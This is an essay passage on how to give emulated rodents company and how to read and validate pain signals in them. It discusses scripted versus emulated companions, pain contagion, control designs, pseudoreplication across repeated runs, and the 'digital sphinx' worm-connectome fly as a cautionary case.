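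Kasai and colleagues describe no control sound. The comparison mice heard neither the cries nor a substitute, so any four hours of loud ultrasound might have had the same effect. They cite an earlier finding that repeated sound stress worsens inflammatory pain in rats, and experiments on a rat model of depression in which both 50 kHz calls and artificial 50 kHz ultrasound had antidepressant-like effects. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare the cries with other tones, and they have not confirmed how much of the recording is audible to mice.

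Two comparisons would help most. Noise with the same frequencies, loudness and rhythm as the cries would show whether the cries themselves matter. Squeaks from a mouse that was restrained but not hurt would show whether the caller's pain matters.

The effect also lasted much longer than the roughly four hours of hyperalgesia that mice develop after an hour with a hurt cage mate. The longer exposure may explain this, but so may stress. *Beyond the three-chamber test*, a review, describes higher stress hormones and more anxious behaviour in mice that heard recordings of certain calls. Four hours of squeaking is also a poor imitation of a hurt mouse, since most of the mice made no sound when Williams and colleagues cut their tails or ears.

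Playing pain cries to an emulated mouse might make it hypersensitive for days without showing whether it recognised another mouse's pain. If the mouse was already injured, the cries could also interfere with a test of pain relief.

### A companion that reacts

Rats will interact with even a very simple robot. The Transmitter's *Robot rat meets real rat science happens* describes a pilot study in which ten rats readily interacted with a robot that had only two responses. It moved towards the rat on its friendly setting and away on its antisocial setting. *Interactive neurorobotics* reports that rats approach, avoid, sniff and follow moving robots much as they do other rats, and argues that a robot has to move by itself to get this response.

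A scripted companion could respond to the emulated rat, which a recording can't do. Rats answer each other's contact calls, so a rule that made the companion reply whenever the emulated rat called might keep an exchange going. Another rule could make it come closer when the rat squeaked.

But sniffing and following may only be curiosity. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* concludes that nobody has established how much social behaviour an inanimate object can elicit from a rat. It calls for controlled tests of appearance, sound, scent and posture.

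One comparison suggests that other features of an animal can matter more than whether it reacts. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* describes an experiment in which mice, which rats hunt, met either a dummy rat or a live rat under anaesthetic. The mice froze less with the dummy and stayed closer to it. The unconscious rat could not react either, so the dummy must have lacked something else, such as smell, warmth or breathing.

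The same is true of the calls that mice make to female urine or to an unconscious intruder. A scripted mouse would need a convincing smell to prompt these calls in an emulated mouse, but it might not need to move.

### A companion that has learned from real rats

The most advanced scripted companion so far is a robot that Jia, Chen and colleagues (2024) built to interact with freely moving rats, described in *Modulating emotional states of rats through a rat-like robot*. It has two front arms, a flexible spine and wheels in place of hind legs, and it learned its movements by imitating real rats. A camera lets it follow a rat, and it chooses a response as the rat moves. According to Sherman (2024), in *AI-powered robot rats fit right in with real rats*, it could pin a rat down, pounce playfully or touch noses, and the researchers coated it in rat urine to help rats accept it. heise's *AI training*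 adds that it kept learning during the encounters.

The robot could interact with a rat for half an hour without a break. BGR's *Robotic Rat With Real Animal Odor Uses AI To Befriend Live Rats* reports that in three half-hour trials, rats gave more alarm calls when the robot pinned them and more positive calls when it touched noses with them or pounced. Jia and colleagues conclude that the robot can change a rat's emotional state by changing how it interacts with the rat.

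The calls support that conclusion, but they don't show that the rats thought the robot was a rat. A rat might give alarm calls when any machine holds it down, and rats make 50 kHz calls when a person tickles them. The urine also makes it hard to tell how much the learned behaviour contributed. Sherman mentions companionship for laboratory rats as a possible use, but half an hour is too short to test this, given how quickly rats can tire of a recording. It is also unknown whether the robot's company would ease a rat's pain.

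Several times a second, a program could use the recent movements of both animals to predict what a real rat would do next, and move the simulated companion's body to match. Xie, Gao and Jia trained a robot controller to do something similar in *Learning Rat-Like Behavioral Interaction Using a Small-Scale Robotic Rat*. By one measure of how varied and unpredictable an interaction is, the robot's behaviour was comparable to that of two real rats.

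There are plenty of recordings to learn from. SFARI's *AI-Powered Tool Maps the Fine Details of Rodent Social Behavior* describes s-DANNCE, a system that tracks rats' whole bodies in three dimensions, even when they touch and partly hide each other. Its developers have mapped over 140 million postures of rats and mice, alone and in company. They have also posted online recordings of rats from seven lines with autism-related mutations. In July 2026, *A Benchmark Dataset for Rat Social and Aggressive Behavior Classification* added overhead videos of pairs of rats, filmed after an intruder entered a resident's cage.

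A companion would learn only what these recordings contain. If it learned mostly from residents and intruders, it would probably be quick to fight. s-DANNCE does not yet include calls, so a companion trained on its data would be mute. SFARI mentions no recordings of injured rats, so the companion would have no examples of how a rat treats a hurt cage mate. If the emulated rat began to limp, the companion might behave as usual. To teach it how to respond, researchers would need recordings of living rats in pain with their cage mates.

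### Does the companion have to respond at the right moment?

Mice pay close attention to what a partner is doing from moment to moment. In Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, two mice got water only if both poked their noses into a hole within 0.75 seconds of each other. A transparent divider with holes in it separated the mice. After training, 76% of pairs did better than chance, and successful mice often waited for their partner. Pairs did worse when the team replaced the divider with a solid, opaque one. The new divider may have blocked smells and sounds as well as the view, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the mice relied on.

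A scripted companion can avoid the poor timing of a recording if it is a program that waits for the animal. Jiang and colleagues also trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task, and the agents learned to pause when their partner was far away.

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) recorded from the same frontal region in two mice at once as they interacted. Some of the mice's brain activity also rose and fell together. This shared activity accounted for about 30% of the variation in inhibitory neurons and about 5% in excitatory ones. The team found no significant shared patterns when a divider separated the mice.

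Only 9% of the variation in the mice's movements was coordinated. Part of the shared activity reflected what the other mouse was doing independently.

The team then trained pairs of agents, each with a small network of 256 units, to play a game in which a chaser tries to collide with an explorer. Shared activity developed in these pairs but was nearly absent in agents trained only to explore, even when they could see the whole arena. When the team removed the ten strongest shared patterns from a chaser's network, the chaser hit the explorer less often and lost sight of it more often.

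An emulated animal's keepers could use this kind of analysis to check whether a companion engages the animal. They could measure how strongly activity in the animal's frontal cortex follows the companion's behavior and compare the result with living pairs. But a strong response would not mean the animal was comforted, because shared activity in mice was highest during fights.

The agents developed shared activity without anything resembling a system for pain, so this activity is not evidence that the companion feels anything. Social behaviour also does not prove that the partner is responding, since trained chasers pursued even an explorer that moved at random.

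### What a script can't supply

A scripted companion begins as a stranger, and mice usually catch pain from a writhing cage mate but not from a writhing stranger.

Rats can learn from past interactions with a robot. Nas, Albayrak and Unal (2025), in *Of rats and robots*, describe an experiment in which rats could free trapped robots and gave priority to those that had helped them before. In their own experiment, a rat learned which of a robot's signals meant a reward, and the robot learned which signal brought the rat over. An emulated rat might get to know a scripted companion in the same way, if its brain model can learn.

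Replacing an animal that the rat already knew would be much harder. If the rat remembered a particular cage mate, the program would have to reproduce that animal's smell, calls and habits, which probably nobody would have recorded. The problem is worse for chimpanzees, whose screams depend on how a listener ranks against the attacker. A scripted listener would have this effect only if the emulated chimpanzee had learned the listener's rank.

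Smell is another gap, because a scripted mouse has no odour except the one its builders choose.

The most important limit of a scripted companion is that it has no pain of its own and can't catch any. It can still stand in for the hurt animal. Its builders could make it writhe, squeak and smell like a mouse with an inflamed paw, then see whether an emulated mouse nearby became hypersensitive. This would test pain contagion in the emulated mouse without hurting a second animal.

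A bystander that is meant to reveal pain has to be an emulation too, because a scripted mouse would become hypersensitive beside a hurt neighbour only if someone had written a rule making it do so.

A scripted companion may also be worse than a real one at easing pain. Sha and colleagues found that inflamed mice became less sensitive after a day with a cage mate, but only if the cage mate had caught the hyperalgesia. A program could copy comforting behavior, but the relief may depend on something less visible, such as a change in smell. In Han and colleagues' experiments, mice that resisted the hyperalgesia groomed and licked their hurt cage mates as much as susceptible mice did. These experiments were separate from Sha's, so the link is only a possibility.

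The table sets out what each kind of companion could probably do for an emulated rodent, judging by the experiments on living ones.

| Companion | What it could draw out | What it could transmit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Approach and occasional calls | Alarm, and possibly hypersensitivity to touch | It can't react, and the animal may soon ignore it. |
| Rule-driven | Approach, sniffing, following and perhaps an exchange of calls | The same, and possibly reassurance | It has no response to anything its rules leave out. |
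| Learned | The same, and play or fighting | The same, and possibly the cues of a hurt animal if it has learned from examples | It may respond wrongly to behaviour that was not in its training data. |
| Emulated | Any social signal, if both animals have the necessary bodies and senses | Pain, fear and relief | It may suffer. |

### A second sufferer, or a lonely first one?

Under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most, an emulated companion deserves the same care as a living animal. It could well be affected by a neighbour's pain, since about 70% of the mice in Han and colleagues' study became hypersensitive after an hour with a hurt cage mate.

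Company could therefore help the hurt animal and still increase total suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of pain counts as 10 for a mouse alone and 7 for a mouse with a companion, and that catching the hyperalgesia counts as 5 for the companion. If the companion has a 70% chance of catching it, that adds an expected 3.5, and the pair's total is 10.5, more than the 10 for the mouse alone. If catching the hyperalgesia counts as only 3, the total falls to 9.1. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because a bystander's von Frey threshold doesn't measure how much discomfort it feels.

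Companions also increase the number of animals in an experiment. Testing every combination of injury, pain relief and company takes eight runs. Four of them include a companion, so the experiment involves 12 emulated animals instead of 8. In one of those four runs, the companion lives with an injured animal that gets no pain relief.

This covers only the drawbacks of adding a companion during a pain experiment. If an emulation runs for months, each animal in a pair may benefit from the other most of the time. The case for an emulated companion is therefore stronger for macaques than for mice, which seem to mind solitude less. It is weaker for animals likely to fight, such as unfamiliar male mice.

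A scripted companion almost entirely avoids the risk of creating a second animal that suffers. An emulation might have feelings mainly because it reproduces a nervous system that has them, whereas a script reproduces only behaviour. The risk is clearly small for a recording or a short list of rules, but less clearly so for a very large learned model, because nobody knows what such a model would need to contain to feel anything.

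An emulated animal with a scripted companion could in effect still be alone while its keepers believed it had company. They might not notice the mistake from its behaviour, because rats will approach a beep and follow a wheeled robot. A bad script might even be worse than none. Mice reacted more to heat after seeing cage mates they could not reach than after seeing no other mouse. Hearing calls but never finding the animal that makes them might have a similar effect, though no one has tested this.

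A scripted companion seems the better choice for short tests on an uninjured emulation. Researchers can use it to check whether the animal hears, approaches and answers, without putting another animal at risk. They can also pause the emulation between tests, so they don't have to leave it alone for long or create a second animal to keep it company.

Studies of how pain spreads or how company eases it are harder to do without an emulated companion. In living mice, switching off the connections from the anterior cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens impaired the transfer of hyperalgesia, so keepers could try the same in the companion to protect it. But if a companion has to share some of the injured animal's pain to relieve it, this protection would also take away the relief. Unless the experiment depends on the pain continuing, treating the injured animal directly would be better for both.

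## How could these signals be read in an emulated animal, and how could the reading be checked?

Nobody can test pain signals in an emulated mammal yet, but experiments on living rodents and simulated flies suggest how to run such a test. The animal's keepers should first check whether it can give and receive the signals, and injure it only if it can.

### Test the voice and the senses first

Living rodents call in many situations that don't hurt. Rats call when they explore a new cage, and male mice call when they encounter fresh female urine. An emulated rodent should do the same, at rates within the range of living animals of the same strain, sex and housing. To test its hearing, the keepers could play it a friendly call and see whether it approaches, then repeat this with its auditory nerve switched off. If it still approaches, it is reacting to something other than the sound.

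Minnick and colleagues tested their fly model before they put it in a body. They chose 15 pathways whose function is known from living flies, stimulated the start of each one and recorded from the end. They set the pass mark for each test before running it. They also ran each test without stimulation and in a network with shuffled wiring. A pathway passed only if the signal got through in the real network, failed to get through in the shuffled one, and had the effect known from living flies. Seven of the 15 passed.

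One of the failures resembles the case of a mute rat. In the model, neurons that detect approaching objects drove the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, but the giant fibre did not drive the motor neuron for the jump. In living flies this connection is partly electrical, and the model had only chemical synapses. When the team added the electrical part by hand, the motor neuron fired. Someone who recorded only from the motor neuron would have concluded that the fly had not detected the object.

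A pathway that works in one setting can also fail in another. The fly's response to sugar passed when the rest of the network was silent, but fell below the pass mark when the team gave every neuron a little random input. An emulated rat's keepers should therefore test its voice in the simulated cage, and with the background activity, that they plan to use for the pain test.

### Six conditions, in simulated and living animals

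The pain test compares an injured animal with an uninjured one when each is alone, with a scripted companion, and with an emulated companion. The uninjured animal should get a harmless injection, as the control mice did in Zhang and colleagues' study of maternal separation, so that the injection itself can't explain any difference between them.

Living animals should go through the same six conditions. A real cage mate can replace the emulated companion, and a robot can replace the scripted one, ideally running the same program. Yu and colleagues have already recorded living rats in the four conditions that need no robot, but someone would have to repeat those with two rats, using equipment that can identify which rat is calling.

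The pattern across conditions matters more than the total number of calls. For example, a living rat might make 100 calls alone when healthy and 20 when hurt, but 50 and 40 with a cage mate. An emulated rat that made 60, 12, 30 and 24 calls in the same conditions would call too little, perhaps because its larynx is slightly wrong, but injury and company would affect its calls in the right proportions. An emulated rat that made 100 calls when healthy and 20 when hurt, with or without a cage mate, would match lone living rats perfectly but fail to reproduce the effect of company.

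Besides an animal given a harmless injection, the keepers should test one that is frightened but unhurt and one that is sick but unhurt, because fear and sickness can produce some of the same signs as pain. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment*, a review, notes that handling, stress and the expectation of something bad can all make rats give alarm calls. Another review, *Pain*, notes that a rodent that stops moving and grooming may be sick, in pain or both.

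A signal can look like a reliable sign of danger if it is never tested with a harmless stimulus. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran the male and female fly connectomes in simulated bodies. The male model gave its take-off signal in 20 of 20 runs when a disc expanded in front of it as if about to hit it, but also in 18 of 20 runs when a drum merely turned around it.

The table sets out what the results would mean for each signal.

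| Signal | Counts in its favour | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Squeak | The animal squeaks at a hard pinch but not a light touch, and numbing the paw stops it. | It squeaks as much at harmless handling, or still squeaks when the paw is numb. |
| Ultrasonic calls when alone | Injury changes calling in the same direction as in living animals that know the cage equally well, and blocking the signals from the paw reverses the change. | Fright or illness changes calling just as much, or blocking the signals makes no difference. |
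| Calls that depend on company | Injury and company together change calling as they do in living animals. | Calling is the same in all three kinds of company, though living animals call differently. |
| Hyperalgesia in a bystander | It appears beside a hurt animal, but not if the keepers have numbed the hurt animal's paw from the start. | It also appears beside a sick or frightened animal that is not hurt. |
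| Scratching or self-biting in a macaque | It increases after an injury while company stays the same, and pain relief reduces it more than an anti-anxiety drug does. | Only the anti-anxiety drug or a companion reduces it. |

Living animals have to pass the same test. If they fail, the signal is a poor sign of pain in any animal. If they pass and the emulation fails, the emulation does not reproduce that signal correctly, and neither its calls nor its silence should count as evidence about whether it is in pain.

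### How much does silence tell us?

An invented example shows why it is worth testing the voice first. An emulated rat has a sore-looking paw, and its keepers put the chance that it is in pain at 0.3. They think that a rat in pain would be silent with probability 0.8. They also think that a comfortable one would be silent with probability 0.6, since its voice may be broken or it may have no audience. If they hear nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance of pain as

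(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36.

The silence has told them almost nothing. Now suppose that they test the rat while it is uninjured and find that it calls readily in this cage. They lower the probability that a comfortable rat would be silent from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of pain becomes

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The same silence now makes pain more likely than not. A call would lower the chance of pain to about 0.10.

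This calculation slightly overstates how strongly silence indicates pain, because it leaves the chance that a rat in pain is silent at 0.8. A broken voice would silence that rat too, so ruling one out should lower both figures. If the only problem had been a 50% chance of a broken voice, the original figures would imply that a rat with a working voice is silent 60% of the time when in pain and 20% of the time when comfortable. Silence would then raise the chance of pain to 0.56, which is still far more informative than before the test.

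The example applies to calls that pain suppresses, as it seemed to in Yu and colleagues' rats. Pain provokes squeaks, so hearing one would raise the probability that the animal is in pain, and silence would lower it.

### Using a bystander as a detector

A second emulated animal could reveal a problem that the first animal's voice does not. A hurt mouse with a broken larynx might still smell or move in a way that makes a neighbour hypersensitive, and the keepers could detect the hypersensitivity with a simulated von Frey test on the neighbour. They wouldn't need to know which cue the neighbour was responding to, as long as the simulation included it.

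In tests by Han and colleagues, some mice consistently resisted the transfer of hyperalgesia, so the builders should model the bystander on a living mouse that reliably catches it. They should avoid the two strains in which Martin and colleagues found no such effect, and mice that were separated from their mothers as pups.

Even a bystander that responds reliably to a cage mate's pain would give false alarms, because it would respond to other conditions too. Mice in withdrawal from morphine or alcohol make their neighbours hypersensitive, and sick mice may do the same. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which chemical cues from mice with tumours changed their cage mates' behaviour and immune activity. Stress also spreads, and *Protocol to study social transmission of stress in group-housed mice* describes a way to study how it passes from restrained mice to cage mates that can't see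 them.

Withdrawal from simulated morphine could distort the keepers' check. If they gave the hurt mouse the drug for several days and then stopped, the mouse would go into withdrawal and might keep its neighbour hypersensitive after the injury had healed. Blocking the signals from the paw instead avoids this problem.

A bystander's reaction can also fail to reveal another animal's pain if the two spend only a short time together. In *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain*, rats that spent 30 minutes with a cage mate whose paw had just been injected with complete Freund's adjuvant did not become hypersensitive. Rats that lived with an injected cage mate were hypersensitive in both hind paws by the next day and remained so for the two weeks of the experiment.

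The effect can also reverse. Smith and colleagues mention that rats become less sensitive to pain after smelling a rat that has received an electric shock. A bystander beside a terrified animal might therefore respond less to pain than one beside a comfortable animal.

False alarms greatly weaken a bystander's reaction as evidence that its neighbour is in pain. If the chance of pain is 0.3 beforehand and the bystander reacts to 70% of neighbours in pain, as in Han and colleagues' study, but also to a hypothetical 10% of neighbours not in pain, a reaction raises the chance of pain to 0.75. With a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 40%, which might be realistic if the neighbour could well be ill, a reaction raises it only to 0.43.

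The keepers could estimate the false-alarm rate without hurting another emulated animal. They could give the bystander recorded nerve responses to bedding from living mice that were healthy, sick, frightened or hurt. If it reacted to every recording except those for healthy mice, they should treat its reaction as a sign of trouble in general, not specifically pain.

### Controls that catch the pain

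Laboratories often keep control animals in the same room as treated ones to match noise, light and temperature. If hyperalgesia can spread between cages, this arrangement can hide the treatment's effect. In Smith and colleagues' alcohol experiment, the water drinkers became almost as sensitive to pain as the mice in withdrawal housed in the same room. A researcher who compared only these two groups would have concluded that withdrawal barely affects pain sensitivity. The team suspects that this is why earlier studies with the same drinking method did not report hypersensitivity.

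A shared simulated room would have the same problem if it carried smells or sounds from one animal to another. The uninjured animals would become more sensitive, the difference between them and the injured ones would shrink, and the keepers might conclude that the injury did not hurt.

Han and colleagues recommend filtering the air, cleaning the testing room thoroughly and never leaving bedding exposed. In a simulation, the keepers can do better by running each control in its own copy of the world, saved before the injury. They must restore the cage as well as the animal, because the used bedding would still smell of a hurt mouse in the next run.

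The data used to build the emulation could also be contaminated. If the builders set its normal paw sensitivity from uninjured mice that lived in a room with injured ones, the emulation would be hypersensitive from the start. An injury might then have little further effect, which could make the emulation seem unusually resistant to pain. The builders should therefore find out where the control animals lived. Segelcke and colleagues provide a suitable baseline for rats, because some of their sham-operated animals lived only with each other.

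### Eight runs are not eight rats

Yu and colleagues recorded eight rats in each lone group. Someone could easily run one emulated rat eight times with slightly different random input and report a group of eight, but all eight runs would come from the same animal.

Suppose that individual rats' average call counts differ with a standard deviation of 30, and that the same rat's count varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 10. The mean of eight living rats, each recorded once, then estimates the average for all rats with a standard error of √((30² + 10²)/8), or about 11 calls. The mean of eight runs of one emulated rat has a standard error of √(30² + 10²/8), or about 30. Even a thousand runs would not bring it below 30, because they all share whatever is unusual about that rat. A researcher who treated the eight runs as eight rats would calculate a standard error of 10/√8, or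 about 3.5, which is far too small.

The same mistake would distort the calculation about silence, because one fault in the model could silence every run. If a comfortable rat with a working voice is silent with probability 0.2 and a rat in pain with probability 0.8, treating three silent runs as independent would raise the estimated probability of pain from 0.3 to 0.96.

In the experiment by Presto and colleagues, the more fearful rats called more under the same pressure on a paw. The example recordings show this in females that had only sham surgery as well as in those with nerve injuries. An emulation of a fearful rat might therefore call a lot at every pinch, and we could learn little from it about how most rats respond.

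Repeated runs of an emulation can be almost identical. In Minnick and colleagues' model, changing the random input barely altered how strongly one region of the nervous system drove another. The 20 flies in their navigation experiment were 20 runs of one connectome.

A second connectome can give a different answer. When Muñoz Arias touched one antenna of the male fly model while the model was not being driven to walk, it backed away in 27 of 32 runs, but the female model did not back away. Either result would have looked convincing on its own. We can't conclude that male and female flies differ, because there was only one connectome from each sex and the two differ in quality.

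Copies are still useful for some comparisons that are impossible with living rats. The keepers can take two copies with the same brain, history and cage, and injure only one. If the two then behave differently, the injury is the cause. This shows what the injury does to one emulated rat, but not how often it would do the same to others.

The keepers could check whether that rat is typical by comparing its calling with the range found in living rats. Eight living rats give only a rough range, because even an emulation as ordinary as any of them would have a 2 in 9 chance of being the noisiest or the quietest of the nine. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 39 living rats. If the builders planned to scan one particular rat, a better method would be to record its calls in harmless situations beforehand and compare the emulation's calls with those recordings.

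### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A more fundamental problem is that an emulation could behave perfectly for reasons that have nothing to do with the original animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme example by using the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to drive a simulated fly.

The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the position and movement of its legs and body. The team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reproducing the recorded leg movements of real flies, and left the worm's own connections unchanged.

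The fly walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between its legs. But worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring contains no information about how to use them. The trained network had learned to walk by using whatever activity the worm's neurons supplied. Those neurons also fired in rhythm with the steps, because signals from the moving legs drove them, so anyone looking for neurons related to walking would have found many.

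The same thing could happen with pain. Suppose a company trains a network to reproduce recordings of injured rats, with a rat connectome somewhere in the middle. The simulated rat limps, licks its paw and squeaks when someone presses on it, and some of its neurons fire with every squeak. The same might happen with a worm's connectome in the middle. If the recordings included pairs of rats, the network could also learn to make the simulated rat call more in company, and the rat would pass the six-condition test without anything resembling a rat's response to injury.

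In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, but they did not test this, and a reviewer asked them to. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends the same control to other modellers in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Two reviewers also pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. One of them suspected that behaviours without a rhythm would be harder to produce.

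The last point is not very reassuring for pain. A flinch or a squeak needs only one response to one stimulus, so it should be easier than walking to produce by training, whatever network connects the two. It would be harder to train a network to reproduce a bystander that becomes hypersensitive after an hour's contact and recovers four hours later, but a flexible enough network could learn that too if its training data included it.

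One reviewer asked how anyone could have known that the model was meaningless if its makers had not said so. This is the main question about an emulated animal that appears to be in pain, and it has three partial answers.

### Keep pain out of the fitting data

An emulation can't have copied the behaviour of injured animals if its builders never adjusted it to match them. If it was fitted only to healthy animals and still limped, guarded its paw and squeaked when hurt, that would be much more convincing than the same behaviour in an emulation trained to produce it. Minnick and colleagues went further by fitting nothing to behaviour and keeping every parameter of an earlier brain model at its published value.

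It is hard to keep pain out of the fitting completely. According to Mineault, the earlier model had a single constant for the strength of all its synapses, which its makers set by trial and error. Muñoz Arias chose that strength separately for each connectome so that the response to sugar stayed selective, and had to make two corrections before smell worked. Such changes are fine, but a builder who notices that an emulated rat is silent when hurt and adjusts its brainstem until it squeaks has fitted pain behaviour by hand. A numbered list of assumptions, like the one of about 150 that Muñoz Arias keeps, would show whether anyone had done this. The builders should also check that the rats in their "healthy" recordings were not in pain, since a rat recorded soon after electrode surgery may be sore.

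### Predict experiments that nobody has done

The builders could publish the emulation's predictions before other researchers run the experiments on living animals, so that the emulation can't have copied the results. This would help because the field as a whole has no standard way to evaluate an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. They want tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

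A good check would be to have the emulation predict the answers to two open questions about living animals: whether nerve injury still makes rats quieter in a chamber they know well, and whether the bedding of a mouse with an inflamed paw still affects other mice if the paw is numb. The six-condition test also includes living rats with a robot for company, and the emulation could predict how those rats call when hurt.

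One correct answer to a yes-or-no question would prove little, since guessing would be right half the time. The chance of guessing five in a row correctly is about 3%. Predictions of size and timing are harder to get right by luck, so fewer of them would be needed.

### Check the circuits

Researchers know some of the circuits that carry these signals in living animals, so the keepers can check whether the emulation uses the same ones. Switching off the path from the anterior cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens should reduce the hyperalgesia that an emulated bystander picks up from a cage mate, as it did in living mice, without making an injured animal less sensitive or stopping fear from spreading. Sukel describes a more specific test from the Stanford study, in which the team marked the cingulate neurons active during a bystander's first meeting with a hurt cage mate. Switching off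 only those neurons prevented hyperalgesia at a second meeting.

Silencing the gate neurons in the midbrain should stop ultrasonic calls. Blocking the path from the periaqueductal gray to the brainstem should also stop them but leave squeaks of pain intact. Neither test is possible on the digital sphinx, because a worm has none of these structures.

Damaging or shuffling a circuit can also mislead, as Muñoz Arias found by rebuilding Minnick and colleagues' navigating fly. The fly's network affected steering only through one number, which represented how attractive the odour was, and a hand-written rule handled the rest of the steering. The rebuilt fly reached about 23 of 32 odour sources, fewer than the original's 30. As in the original, shuffling the wiring lowered the score, this time to about 6, which made the wiring seem essential. But when Muñoz Arias fixed the attractiveness number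 at a high value, the fly reached about 23 sources whether its wiring was intact or shuffled, and about 25 with the relevant part of its brain disabled.

This weakens the evidence that the fly's navigation depends on anything in its measured wiring other than that one number. It does not affect the 15 pathway tests, because Minnick and colleagues ran them outside the body, where the steering rule played no part.

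An emulated rat could have the same flaw. Suppose its builders add a rule that makes it squeak and limp whenever activity in one group of neurons passes a threshold. Damage to the path from the paw would then stop the squeaking and limping, and the path would look like a pain circuit even if the rule produced all of the behaviour. To detect this, the keepers could disconnect the rest of the brain and hold that group's activity above the threshold. If the rat still squeaked and limped normally, the rule would be producing the behaviour.

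### If the emulation passes every check

An emulation that passed all these tests would respond to injury and affect its neighbours as the living animal does, through the same circuits as far as anyone has traced them. This would show that the two are functionally similar and that the emulation is not empty in the way the digital sphinx is. Under Sandberg's principle, its keepers would have strong reason to give it pain relief and suitable company.

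Even if a reading of these signals passed its checks, that would not prove that the emulation feels anything, because experience may depend on the physical hardware, and no further test of behaviour or circuits could settle whether it does.

The comparison is also limited by the measurements made on living animals. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only reflexes in their bystanders, so even an exact match with their results would show only that the emulation reproduces those reflexes. A better standard would include choices, such as the Stanford bystanders' preference for a cooler floor.
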